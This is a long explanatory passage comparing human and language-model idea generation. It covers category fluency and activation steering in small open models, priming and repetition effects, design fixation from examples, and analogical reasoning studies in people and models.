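Domanti and colleagues compared networks as well as lists. They gave ChatGPT-4o the same tasks as the 81 students, in 81 separate chats, and built a network from each group's free associations and lists of animals, fruit and vegetables. The model's network was more rigid than that of either the less original or the more original half of the students. Its average path was 4.38 links, and its modularity was 0.692, compared with 0.666 for the less original half and 0.662 for the more original half. They also report that an earlier study of animal lists from several models found the same pattern of longer paths, less clustering and higher modularity.

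If rigid networks limited originality in models as they are thought to in people, ChatGPT-4o should have had the least original ideas. But when judges rated uses for a shoe and a fork, its ideas averaged 1.99, slightly above those of the less original students (1.97) and below those of the more original ones (2.11). Domanti and colleagues suggest that the model's speed or settings may have made up for its rigid network, or that some students were tired or not very motivated.

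The comparison has a more basic problem. The method links two animals when the same lists tend to include both. Each student's list comes from a different memory, so the overlaps reveal something about how people in the group organise animals. But all 81 chats came from the same weights, so their overlaps show how one model's answers vary from run to run. That variation depends on sampling and post-training as well as on what the model knows about animals. A rigid network could mean only that the model tends to write a few standard lists.

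The similarity of the lists is also weaker evidence about how models search than it looks. Models learned from text that people wrote, presumably including many lists of animals, so they would tend to put a cow next to a pig however they search. *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* shows how much of the human pattern they have picked up. When the researchers fed people's lists into a model and grouped the animals by its attention patterns, the borders between groups fell where people had paused for longer. The correlation of 0.70 in Lacosse and colleagues' study therefore describes the lists themselves, and would be much the same whether a model forages or has only learned which animals people mention together.

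### Looking inside a model as it searches

Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, found that a language model generating lists in the human style needed an extra cue to leave one group for another. This left open whether anything inside models corresponds to staying or leaving, which Leckie and colleagues investigated in September 2026. Peter Todd, one of the three psychologists who proposed the foraging theory, co-authored both that study and Lacosse and colleagues' study.

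The study used five open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In each experiment, the researchers asked each model 100 times, in one line, to name as many different animals as it could. The lists averaged 36 to 65 animals, in clusters of two or three. The researchers counted a switch only when an animal shared no category with the one before it. Since an alligator counts as both a reptile and a water animal, going from snake to alligator to shark involves no switch.

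Their main tool was the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer into words. It estimates how changes in that layer affect the model's output, and so which words the layer makes the model more likely to produce. These aren't necessarily the next words. For example, when a model is about to output that the fourth planet from the sun is Mars, the lens may show "red". The researchers used the lens on four of the models because no ready-made one existed for the smaller Llama.

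They first tested whether models switch when a category runs out. At each point in a list, they took the lens's top 25 words and counted the animals from the current category that the model hadn't yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch. The correlations ranged from about −0.3 to −0.5, depending on the model and the layer, so this count explained roughly 10 to 25 per cent of the variation in switching.

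That is what foraging predicts, but so does almost any other theory. A writer who keeps to one topic and avoids repeats has to change topic more often as there is less left to name. Leckie and colleagues therefore compared their count with a cruder one, the number of animals in the category that the model hadn't named, whether or not the lens showed them. The lens count did better, but not by much. In the larger Gemma, its correlation was stronger by up to 0.14. In the smaller Gemma and in Llama, the advantage was less than 0.1 and reliable only in the last fifth of the layers. In Qwen, it was never reliable. So there is clear evidence in only one of the four models that the animals most active inside the model matter more than the animals that are left.

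The lens can show a category word such as "water" even when the model is writing only animal names. Leckie and colleagues found that a category's label grew stronger in the few items before the model switched into that category, then spiked at the switch. Labels for other categories also rose beforehand but dropped at the switch, which suggests that several categories compete before the model switches to one.

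Most of the effect comes at the switch. In the larger Gemma model, the gap between the label of the coming category and an unrelated label was 0.16 one item before the switch and 1.71 at the switch. The spike is expected, since a model writing "dolphin" would probably have water-related concepts active anyway. The small early rise is more interesting because it suggests that the next category starts to form before the model has named any of its members.

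Correlations like these can't show that the activations cause the switch, so the researchers changed the activations. They stopped a model in the middle of a cluster, added a push towards another category and checked whether the next animal came from it. Pushing with the average of the category's animals worked up to 68 per cent of the time in the larger Gemma, and pushing with a label alone worked up to 45 per cent. The label result is more informative about the search, because pushing a model towards "shark" and "whale" just before it writes comes close to giving it the answer. The push with animals did tend to work best in the final layers. Pushing towards the label "water", which isn't an animal, worked best in the middle and later-middle layers of most models, where the model still had to get from the category to one of its members.

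### Pushing a model to stay or to leave

The last experiment looked for a pattern of activations that marks a switch in any category. Leckie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from the activations just before the model named an animal, whether it was about to switch. They then tested the classifier on categories not used in training. In the larger Gemma, at the best layer, it ranked a switch above a non-switch 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The activations also moved steadily towards the "switch" pattern the longer a cluster went on, much like the rising activity in the human brain.

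When the researchers added this pattern to the larger Gemma's activations at one layer, its switching rate rose from 29 per cent to 70 per cent. Subtracting it lowered the rate to 7 per cent. Random patterns of the same size did not have these effects. The method worked on most of the models at the layers where it was most effective, though Llama 3.1 8B was hard to make switch less, and Qwen was so easily disrupted that it needed a much smaller change.

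The sample lists show that steering also made the model repeat animals, though it had been told to name different ones. When steered towards switching, it went from wolf to sloth to octopus to owl, and came back to sloth within a dozen animals. When steered towards staying, it listed farm animals and named "cow" three times in the first twelve, so its low switching rate came partly from repetition. A person who decides to stick with farm animals soon runs out of them and stops or moves on.

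The experiment is the best evidence so far that people and models search by a similar process. The models have a signal that builds up during a cluster and helps determine when it ends, and people may well have one too. The models were not designed to have this signal, so it must have come from training. However, the similarity does not show that models forage. Under the marginal value theorem, a forager compares its current patch with what it could expect elsewhere, and Leckie and colleagues did not test whether the models make that comparison. The models may instead have learned that clusters in human lists tend to last for a few items, and they may use the signal to reproduce that pattern.

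Small models are useful because researchers can examine and alter every activation, and because naming animals is easy enough for a model with 2 billion parameters. Leckie and colleagues say it is an open question whether the strongest models work the same way. Lacosse and colleagues offer a partial answer from a model with 70 billion parameters. While it read lists written by people, its later layers gave animals from the current category an average probability of 0.0008 just before a switch, compared with 0.0035 at other times. But a classifier using the model's activations could barely identify the switches in those lists, ranking them correctly 57 per cent of the time. It reached 96 per cent only on examples the researchers made up with exaggerated jumps. Because the model was reading lists and not writing its own, these results are stronger evidence that it recognises switches than of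 how it makes them.

Even if the signals turn out to match, one difference in process remains. Leckie and colleagues treat the model's lower confidence at a switch as the counterpart of a person's longer pause. During a pause, a person keeps searching, perhaps trying out a category and dropping it, until something comes to mind. The five models in the experiment answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. They do the same amount of computing for every token, however hard the step, and have to write something at the end of it. A reasoning model can search more like a person, because it can write several categories into its context and compare them before it names the next animal.

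## How do earlier words and examples shape the next idea?

The things people have come across earlier usually make related words and ideas come to mind more easily, an effect psychologists call priming. Someone who has just walked past a building site will probably think of different uses for a brick than someone who has just come home from the gym. Earlier text has a similar effect on a language model, which calculates every token from the text already in its context. Earlier material often helps, but it can also keep a new idea too close to an old one.

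### Priming and blocking in people

People recognise the word "nurse" more quickly if they have just read "doctor", an effect called semantic priming. They also recognise it more quickly if they have recently read "nurse" itself, which is called repetition priming. In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Smith gives the example of people who see the word TEQUILA and later find it easier to complete TE-UI-A. People whose brain damage prevents them from deliberately remembering recent events also show this effect, so it doesn't depend on consciously recalling the word.

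Priming can also make a problem harder. In an experiment by Smith and a colleague, people who had seen ANALOGY had great difficulty completing A-L--GY as ALLERGY, because ANALOGY looks as if it should fit. Warning them not to think about the earlier words didn't help. Smith found similar interference in the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that links three others. For cat, sleep and board, the answer is "walk", and people did worse on such problems if they had recently seen a misleading word such as "black".

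Smith explains these results as competition between answers. He compares memory to a bag from which a person draws items and puts them back, except that drawing an item makes it easier to draw again. Suppose someone knows ten uses for a brick, all equally easy to recall at first, and recalling a use doubles its strength. After they have named three uses, those three hold 6 of the 13 units of strength. Their next attempt therefore has a 46 per cent chance of bringing back a use they have already named, compared with 30 per cent if recall had no effect on strength. This invented example shows how a search can slow down long before the person has named every use they know.

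An experimenter can create the same imbalance by giving people reminders. In part-list cueing, people learn a list of words, and some of them see a few of those words again just before they try to recall the rest. These people recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminder. The usual explanation is that the reminder words become so easy to retrieve that they crowd out the others.

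A familiar method can also block a new one. In a puzzle by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people use three jars to measure out a given amount of water. With jars of 8, 35 and 3 units, they can get 21 by filling the second jar, then pouring out enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems that this method solves, people get jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The old method gives 42, and people often get stuck, although the answer is simply 28 minus 3. Psychologists call this fixation.

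### How examples narrow people's ideas

In 1991, Smith and David Jansson tested whether examples have this effect on designers. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them a sample design first. Both groups produced the same number of designs, but students who had seen the sample were far more likely to include its features, even the bad ones. The sample measuring cup lacked an overflow device that the task called for, and students who had seen it tended to leave the device out too. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw, and students who had seen it kept drawing both, even though the researchers had pointed out the problem and forbidden them. Professional engineers showed the same effect.

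When people design something practical, such as a spill-proof cup, they may copy an example simply because they struggle to think of another solution. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) therefore used tasks with no correct solution. In the first of three experiments, 94 students had 20 minutes to invent toys and another 20 to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. Some of the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds just before each task. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity.

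Students in both groups drew about three toys and three creatures each. Those who had seen the examples gave 37 per cent of their creatures a tail, compared with 15 per cent in the other group, and used a ball in 31 per cent of their toys, compared with 11 per cent. Four legs and electronics were only slightly more common in their drawings, and those differences could have been due to chance.

The students might have thought the researchers wanted something like the examples. To check, Smith and colleagues ran another experiment in which 80 students, in four groups of 20, invented creatures. One group saw no examples, one saw the examples without further instructions, one was told that such examples restrict creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible, and one was told that their ideas should resemble the examples.

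| Group | Creatures with a tail | Creatures with four legs | Creatures with antennae | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 13% | 20% | 16% |
| Examples only | 34% | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| Examples, "be different" | 53% | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Examples, "be similar" | 62% | 39% | 31% | 44% |

The students who tried to be different copied at least as much as those with no special instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the copying was unintentional. But the groups were small, and the gap between the students who saw no examples and those who saw them without special instructions was not quite statistically significant. The students may have tried to be different in other ways, such as the shape of the body, without noticing that all three examples had tails. The earlier study with the forbidden straws is better evidence that copying can be unintentional, because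 its students knew exactly what to avoid.

People can also pick up a theme from examples. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed people examples whose shared features all suggested hostility. The people then gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. Copying can't explain this, but semantic priming can, since thinking of one hostile feature makes others easier to think of.

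The evidence is weaker for designers than for students drawing creatures. *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* (Marsh et al., 1996) again found conformity to examples in three new experiments. But *Fixation Effects* (1993) reports that attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's result mostly failed, and that apparent fixation seemed to depend on how familiar people already were with existing designs. *Design fixation*, a paper on the psychology behind the effect, adds that the same researchers did not find it in students of architecture and industrial design but later found it in advanced mechanical engineering students. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar studies, found that methods and results varied greatly.

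Fixation isn't always bad for originality either. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that examples led people to produce ideas in fewer categories, but that those ideas were more novel. Both can be true if the examples are unusual. A designer who has just seen a strange chair may draw five similar variations of it that are unlike what other designers would draw.

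### What a break does

If recent cues block better ideas, people should do better once the cues have faded. Smith uses this to explain incubation, the improvement that sometimes comes from taking a break from a problem. He thinks a break helps because the unhelpful idea weakens and new surroundings suggest a different first step. He says there is no evidence for the common view that incubation comes from unconscious work on the problem.

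In one test of this account, Smith and a colleague used picture puzzles in which the position of words stands for a phrase. One puzzle showed "search" high on the page and "and" low, and the answer was "search high and low". Some people also saw the misleading clue "destroy", which suggests "search and destroy". The clue made the puzzle harder, but less so when more time passed between attempts.

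The creature and toy experiments are less clear. In one, Smith and colleagues showed 66 students the examples for both tasks at the start, so that the second task began 23 minutes later, and showed another 25 students no examples. Among students who drew creatures straight away, the average share of drawings with the three example features was 42 per cent for those who had seen examples and 19 per cent for those who had not. After the delay, the shares were 26 and 10 per cent. The gap shrank from 23 points to 16, but the change was not statistically significant. The delayed comparison included only 36 students, too few to detect anything but a large change. Smith and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might be necessary.

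### The prompt as a prime

A model's prompt affects its next word through attention. In the earlier temperature example, the model gave "doorstop" a raw score of 4, "bookend" 2 and "drum" 1 after the text "A brick makes a good", so "drum" had a probability of about 0.04. Suppose the text had started with a sentence about a band that had lost its percussion instruments, and attention to this sentence raised the score of "drum" to 4. Without any change to the model's weights, the probabilities would become 0.47 for "doorstop", 0.47 for "drum" and 0.06 for "bookend".

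Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which run in parallel and assign their own weights to the earlier text. Some heads promote repetition by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and making whatever followed it more likely to follow again. A model can therefore pick up a pattern from its prompt after seeing it once.

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) compared this kind of repetition effect in models and people. They tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, seven base and eight instruction-tuned. In one task, the models sorted 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", into living and nonliving things. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Ren and Wang measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and recorded how much this margin grew between the first and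 fourth appearance.

Repetition increased the margin by 5.0 to 6.9 in base models. A gain of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150. The number of words between appearances made no detectable difference. Six of the eight instruction-tuned models gained less, between 2.1 and 3.8. In the other two, the margin fell, by 1.6 in Mistral and by 4.1 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Instruction-tuned models also tended to benefit less as the gap between appearances grew. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the margin shrank by 0.30 for every extra word, compared with a statistically undetectable 0.03 in the base version.

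The other task was closer to coming up with ideas, because it had many acceptable answers. The models completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his", for which people might say "back", "leg" or "rash". Each of 21 target words was a fairly unlikely ending to four different sentences, so a model that had already seen "rash" as an answer to one sentence could reuse it in another. This time, repetition helped every model at least a little. Base models again gained more than instruction-tuned ones, and only the instruction-tuned models gained less at longer gaps.

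Forty people did a shorter version of the sorting task. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds on a word's first appearance to 539 on its fourth, and the benefit shrank as the gap between repetitions grew. Another 38 people completed sentences. They gave the target word 11 per cent of the time if they had not read it earlier, 28 per cent if they had read it once and 42 per cent if they had read it three times. With seven sentences in between, they still gave it 20 per cent of the time. Like instruction-tuned models, people lost some of the benefit at longer gaps, but repetition never hindered them. Response times and probabilities are in different units, so only the shapes of the effects are comparable.

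Ren and Wang describe base models as automatic, because they respond to a repeated word regardless of what came between, and instruction-tuned models as controlled, because they evaluate the word afresh in its context. Other tests in the same paper suggest that this description is too simple. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with dots, leaving "tiger" in the context but removing "living", base models kept only about 15 per cent of their gain from repetition. Most of that gain therefore came from having the earlier answer in the context, not from seeing the word again. In instruction-tuned models, the same change made repetition a hindrance on average.

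They also tested whether attention to the earlier appearances causes the effect. In two base models, they identified the ten attention heads whose attention to those appearances best predicted the gain, and switched them off. The gain fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in Llama 3 and from 5.5 to 1.8 in Qwen 2.5. Switching off ten random heads reduced the gain by less than one point in each model. This is strong evidence that the identified heads cause much of the repetition effect in base models.

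In the instruction-tuned versions, switching off the corresponding heads made almost no difference. Ren and Wang suggest that post-training may have weakened the link between looking back and answering. However, they chose the heads by how well attention predicted the gain, and in instruction-tuned models it hardly did, so the ten they switched off may not have included the heads that mattered.

It is also uncertain why repetition hinders some models. Ren and Wang mention that post-training may have taught models to avoid repeating themselves. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger instruction-tuned models benefited less from repetition, and only the largest was hindered. But size can't be the whole explanation, because repetition hindered Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, and helped Phi-4, which has 14 billion. Nobody has run these tests on the much larger models that most people now use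 for creative work.

### Priming in what models write

Ren and Wang measured the probabilities of particular answers. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) instead looked at what seven base models wrote when they could continue freely. English has two ways to describe giving something, as in "The woman gave the man the book" and "The woman gave the book to the man". The models read a sentence of one type and then completed an opening such as "The student sent the".

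All seven models used a given sentence type more often after reading an example of it than after reading no example, an unrelated sentence or an example of the other type. The effect was generally stronger when the new sentence mentioned a person from the example. Completions that reused the sentence type were also closer to the example in meaning and shared more words with it. Even when the opening had nothing to do with the example, the small model Phi-2's completions had an average similarity in meaning to the example of 0.36 if they reused the sentence type and 0.26 if they didn't.

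Someone who gives a model a sample paragraph may get back its structure, subject matter and vocabulary as well as its style, since these seem to carry over together. Pucci and colleagues caution that they found an association, and that shared words might strengthen the shared structure or the reverse. They studied one English construction, tested no instruction-tuned models and did not compare the models with people on the same sentences, though people in general also tend to reuse sentence types they have just heard.

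### Design fixation in models

Researchers have also begun to use the term "fixation" for models' ideas, though usually not to mean copying an example. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) asked ten novice designers to design office chairs with GPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney, and compared the 96 resulting designs with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design competition.

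Chen and colleagues describe four kinds of fixation in GPT-4o's text. Some descriptions, such as one of a chair made of interlocking pieces inspired by a puzzle, sounded creative but gave no working mechanism. Themes recurred regardless of the request. One designer wanted a soft, cosy chair on the theme of clouds, but GPT-4o kept describing sleek modern tech offices, presumably because of cloud computing. The model also tended to return to common design words, so a request for a bamboo chair produced one with an "ergonomic structure". Finally, it adapted poorly to a change of setting. When a designer asked for a pet area for someone working from home, it kept making suggestions suited to office chairs.

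The pet area seems most likely to have been primed by the context, because the model had an office-chair task to draw on. The bamboo chair seems more like a habit from training. Jansson and Smith could separate these causes in people by showing the sample to only half of their participants, but Chen and colleagues had no such comparison.

Their numerical result is also less informative than it seems. They report that about 67 per cent of the different keywords in the GPT-4o descriptions, and 78 per cent of those in the competition entries, did not appear in the other set. But the two sets share 86 keywords, so the percentages differ only because the GPT-4o set contains 266 different keywords and the competition set contains 398. Longer or more numerous descriptions would raise a set's percentage. The competition entries are also finished professional work, whereas the novices had half an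 hour.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more controlled test of whether prompts can get models away from familiar ideas. They wrote 81 design briefs, such as an irrigation system or a way to promote diversity at a university, and made six variants of each by adding adjectives that ranged from traditional to surprising. They combined the briefs with 25 prompts and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the prompts imitated techniques that people use to escape fixation, such as brainstorming or the engineering method TRIZ.

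The prompts that imitated these techniques produced more novel ideas than plain requests did. Short prompts that told the model to go beyond obvious answers and include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions" were among the best, and they beat most of the elaborate procedures. The researchers measured novelty as an idea's distance in meaning from the ideas that plain requests produced. Telling a model to be wild will almost certainly increase that distance whether or not the ideas are good, and no people rated the results. Even with the best prompts, different models still produced similar ideas, which leaned towards digital technology.

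Surprising adjectives also made ideas more novel, but they made the ideas on each list more alike. This would be expected if the adjective acts as a prime, pulling every idea on the list in the same unusual direction. Similarly, in the meta-analysis of human designers, examples led to fewer categories of ideas but more novel ideas.

Instructions to be different worked for the models in IDEAFix, while the same kind of instruction failed with the students who drew creatures. But only the students had just seen examples to avoid, so the results don't show that models follow such instructions better than people do. A fair test would show the three creatures to both groups and then tell both to avoid them.

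### Primes that fade and primes that stay

A person's memory of an earlier example fades on its own, but in a chat with a model the example stays in the context, word for word, until the user or the software clears it. If someone leaves a chat overnight, the same earlier ideas are still in the context the next morning, including the bad ones. Deng, Brucks and Toubia have documented fixation within a single session.

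However, text that stays in the context doesn't always keep its influence. In Ren and Wang's experiments, most instruction-tuned models benefited less from an earlier word as the gap grew. The growing amount of other text can't fully explain this, because the base models processed just as much and showed no decline. Post-training seems to have caused the decline, which looks like fading memory but may have little to do with human forgetting. The gaps were at most 15 words or seven sentences, so the results are weak evidence about an example that a user pasted in at the beginning of a long conversation.

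Priming doesn't fade at a predictable rate in people either. The students who drew creatures 23 minutes after seeing the examples still copied them. But people can leave a problem and come back with new cues in mind, and Smith's account of incubation depends on that as much as on forgetting.

Opening a new chat removes the earlier examples completely, which a person cannot do with memories. But the model still has the same weights and the same most common answers, such as GPT-5.4's "quasar". To get the equivalent of a person's fresh start, the user also has to change the prompt. The adjectives in Carichon and colleagues' study suggest that a single unexpected word can be enough to change the model's ideas.

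## Do people and models make analogies in the same way?

Students who had seen creatures with tails tended to draw tails themselves. An analogy also reuses part of an earlier case, but that part is a pattern of relations, which can fit a case that looks completely different. *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* (Holyoak, 2025) gives the example of a Roman engineer who compared sound to water. Sound bounces off a wall and makes an echo, much as water waves bounce off a shore, so sound might travel in waves too.

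The engineer had to think of water (finding a source), match the parts of the two situations, such as the wall and the shore (mapping), and then conclude something new about sound (inference). People are fairly good at mapping and inference once they have a source, but they often fail to find one. Most tests of language models put the source in the prompt, so they cover only mapping and inference.

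### Matching relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the most influential account of mapping, structure-mapping theory, in the early 1980s. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, define an analogy as a one-to-one match between two situations in which the same relations hold among the things in each, whether or not the things themselves are alike. "Heat is like water" is an analogy because heat flows from hot to cold much as water flows downhill. "Milk is like water" is a literal similarity because the two liquids share both properties and behaviour. "The glass tabletop gleamed like water" is only a surface similarity.

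Any two situations have countless relations in common, so the theory also needs a rule for which ones matter. Gentner's rule, the systematicity principle, is that people prefer to match relations that are connected to each other, especially by cause and effect. A relation between two things, such as a hunter shooting at a hawk, is a first-order relation. A relation between relations, such as the shot missing because the arrow had no feathers, is a higher-order relation. People give the most weight to matches that include higher-order relations.

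The standard test case is a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy it, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) gives a story with a matching solution. A general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are all mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general sends a small group down each road, timed so that they all reach the fortress together. The doctor can likewise aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. The table below simplifies Gick and Holyoak's own comparison.

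| Relation | Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| The target is in the middle of something | fortress in the country | tumour in the body |
| Someone wants to overcome it by force | general, with an army | doctor, with rays |
| Full force along one path causes harm, **which prevents** a direct attack | the whole army sets off the mines | strong rays destroy healthy tissue |
| A small force alone is too weak | one small group | one weak ray |
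| **So** the person divides the force | small groups on different roads | *weak rays from different directions* |
| The parts arrive together | groups meet at the fortress | *rays meet at the tumour* |
| **As a result**, the target falls | the army captures the fortress | *the rays destroy the tumour* |

The two columns share no objects, but their relations match, including the causal ones in bold. Someone who matches the first four rows can infer the italic entries.

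Like most useful analogies, this one needs some adjustment. The story mentions many roads, but the solver has to come up with the idea of many routes to the tumour. The mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them. A general can split up an army by giving an order, but the doctor probably needs several machines.

### Solving the problem with and without a hint

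In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had the fortress story in front of them and knew that it might help. Of these, 76 per cent proposed the solution in full or in part, compared with 8 per cent of students who had no story. A third group read about a general who splits up his army in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country can see. Only 49 per cent of this group did so, which suggests that people match the problems as well as the solutions.

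A later experiment tested whether people would think of the story on their own. 27 students memorised three stories, including the fortress story, in what looked like a memory study, and then worked on the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 (92 per cent) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 (20 per cent) did. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 noticed the analogy.

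The groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 32 to 34 of its 43 details on average. The students without a hint could presumably have used the story, but it didn't come to mind.

Removing the other two stories helped somewhat. Of 17 students who memorised only the fortress story, 41 per cent solved the problem without a hint. Another 20 students worked on the problem for ten minutes before reading the story. This should have made the story's relevance easier to see, but only 35 per cent solved the problem on their second attempt. After a hint, the total rose to about three-quarters in each group.

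The groups were small, and the experiments used a single problem. But the effect of the hint is well established, and Bauernschmidt later replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Gentner and colleagues summarise the early studies as showing that about 10 per cent of people solve the problem without a story, 30 per cent with one, and 75 per cent with a story and a hint. Being stuck may help people notice an analogy in some conditions, although it didn't in Gick and Holyoak's experiment. In a study by Christensen and Schunn (2005), people who had failed to solve a puzzle did better after coming across an analogous clue, even though nobody had told them it was relevant.

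A good source also limits the other solutions people think of, much as design examples cause fixation. Students who had read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.2 solutions other than the intended one, compared with 2.1 for students given no story. Only 2 per cent of those who had read it suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 per cent of those given no story.

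A bad source can also mislead. In another experiment, students first suggested their own ways to capture the fortress, and 24 of them proposed sending small groups one after another down the same road. Of these, 42 per cent went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 14 per cent of the other students. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still gets the same total dose as the tumour.

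### Why look-alikes come to mind first

Gick and Holyoak's students failed to find a source that had nothing visibly in common with the problem. To test whether they failed because of this lack of visible similarity, Gentner and colleagues had 30 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

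About a week later, the students read three types of new story and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. A surface match had similar characters and events but a different plot. In one, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, but he shoots her with an arrow that carries them. An analogy had the same plot with different characters. In one, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, then wins its neighbour's friendship by selling it computers. The third type shared only the events, so the country sells its computers first and its neighbour attacks it anyway. The students then rated how well they could draw conclusions about one story from the other, which the researchers called soundness.

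| New story | What it shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface match | characters and events | 78% | 2.80 |
| Analogy | events and causal plot | 44% | 4.40 |
| Events only | events | 25% | 2.74 |

So the stories students recalled most often were not the ones they considered most useful. The instructions may have encouraged this result by warning students that a merely "superficial" resemblance was a weak match. But the pattern was the same in a later experiment, when Gentner and colleagues removed the warning and had other people do the ratings. In a further study, people choosing between possible matches could tell them apart by their plots, so they had not forgotten or missed the causal structure.

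Structure does help people remember, since analogies brought back more stories than shared events alone did. Gentner and colleagues also mention an experiment by Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh in which surface and structural similarity had about equal effects on whether people thought of the source, but only structural similarity affected whether they could use it. The evidence that surface similarity matters more for finding a source than for using one is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters more than structure. Knowledge helps mainly after a source comes to mind. In a study by Laura Novick, expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought first of problems that only looked similar, but they rejected them sooner.

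Forbus, Gentner and Law built a computer model of how one thing reminds people of another. They point out that most remindings are mundane, as when one bicycle reminds someone of another. Their model first searches quickly for memories with similar content, then compares the structure of those few more slowly. This is a sensible way to search a large memory, because things that look alike usually behave alike. But the first search may miss an analogy from a distant field, because its content is too different.

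### Can models complete analogies?

Four decades after the radiation study, Holyoak studied analogy again, this time in language models. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of problem: number grids, letter strings, word analogies and stories, including some of Gentner's. In a simple letter-string problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In harder versions, the letters might come in pairs or run backwards.

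GPT-3 did better than the average student on the grids and letter strings, although the best student got every grid right. It also tended to do worse on the same problems as the students. The correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.70 across types of letter-string problem and 0.39 across types of grid. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared process than equal scores are, but some problems have more rules to work out and would probably be harder for any solver.

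Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem with the fortress story in the prompt. That is like the condition in which students could reread the story, so it does not test whether a model would think of the story on its own. The problem has been a textbook example for decades, so a model today can probably recall the answer without using an analogy.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West argued that GPT-3 might have done well because its training text contained similar problems. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks* that they had written many of the problems from scratch. For example, the grids used an entirely new format, and some letter-string problems required the model to apply a change in letters to words such as "cold cool warm".

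A stronger test changes the alphabet without making the analogy harder. Suppose the letters e and m swap places, so that the alphabet runs "a b c d m f g h i j k l e n" and so on. In this alphabet, "a b c d" becomes "a b c m", so "i j k l" should become "i j k e". Someone who falls back on the usual alphabet will write "i j k m" instead.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models analogy problems that used alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, or alphabets made of symbols. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review of the field, people did significantly better than any of the models, and even small changes to the alphabet made the models perform significantly worse.

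Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Webb, Holyoak and Lu argue that results on altered alphabets support their view that models can reason by analogy. A model might understand the analogy but lose track of the order of an unfamiliar alphabet. To check for this, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came before or after another in the new alphabets. They report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that accuracy was generally high, so the models mostly understood what "next letter" meant. This makes simple confusion less likely, but models that can find one next letter might still make mistakes in problems that require several such steps.

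The models in this dispute are now several generations old, and there seem to be no published results on altered alphabets for the strongest models of 2026. A current reasoning model would probably do far better, because it can write the new alphabet into its context and count along it. The older results still matter for whether people and models make analogies in the same way. GPT-3 had beaten students on the ordinary alphabet, but people did much better than the GPT models on altered ones. At least for those models, a good score partly depended on familiar material.

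### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also look for the steps of an analogy in a model's activations. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5, three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models completed analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The researchers kept only problems for which a model already knew both facts, and dropped any it could solve without the first pair, since it might write "George Orwell" after "1984" without using the analogy.

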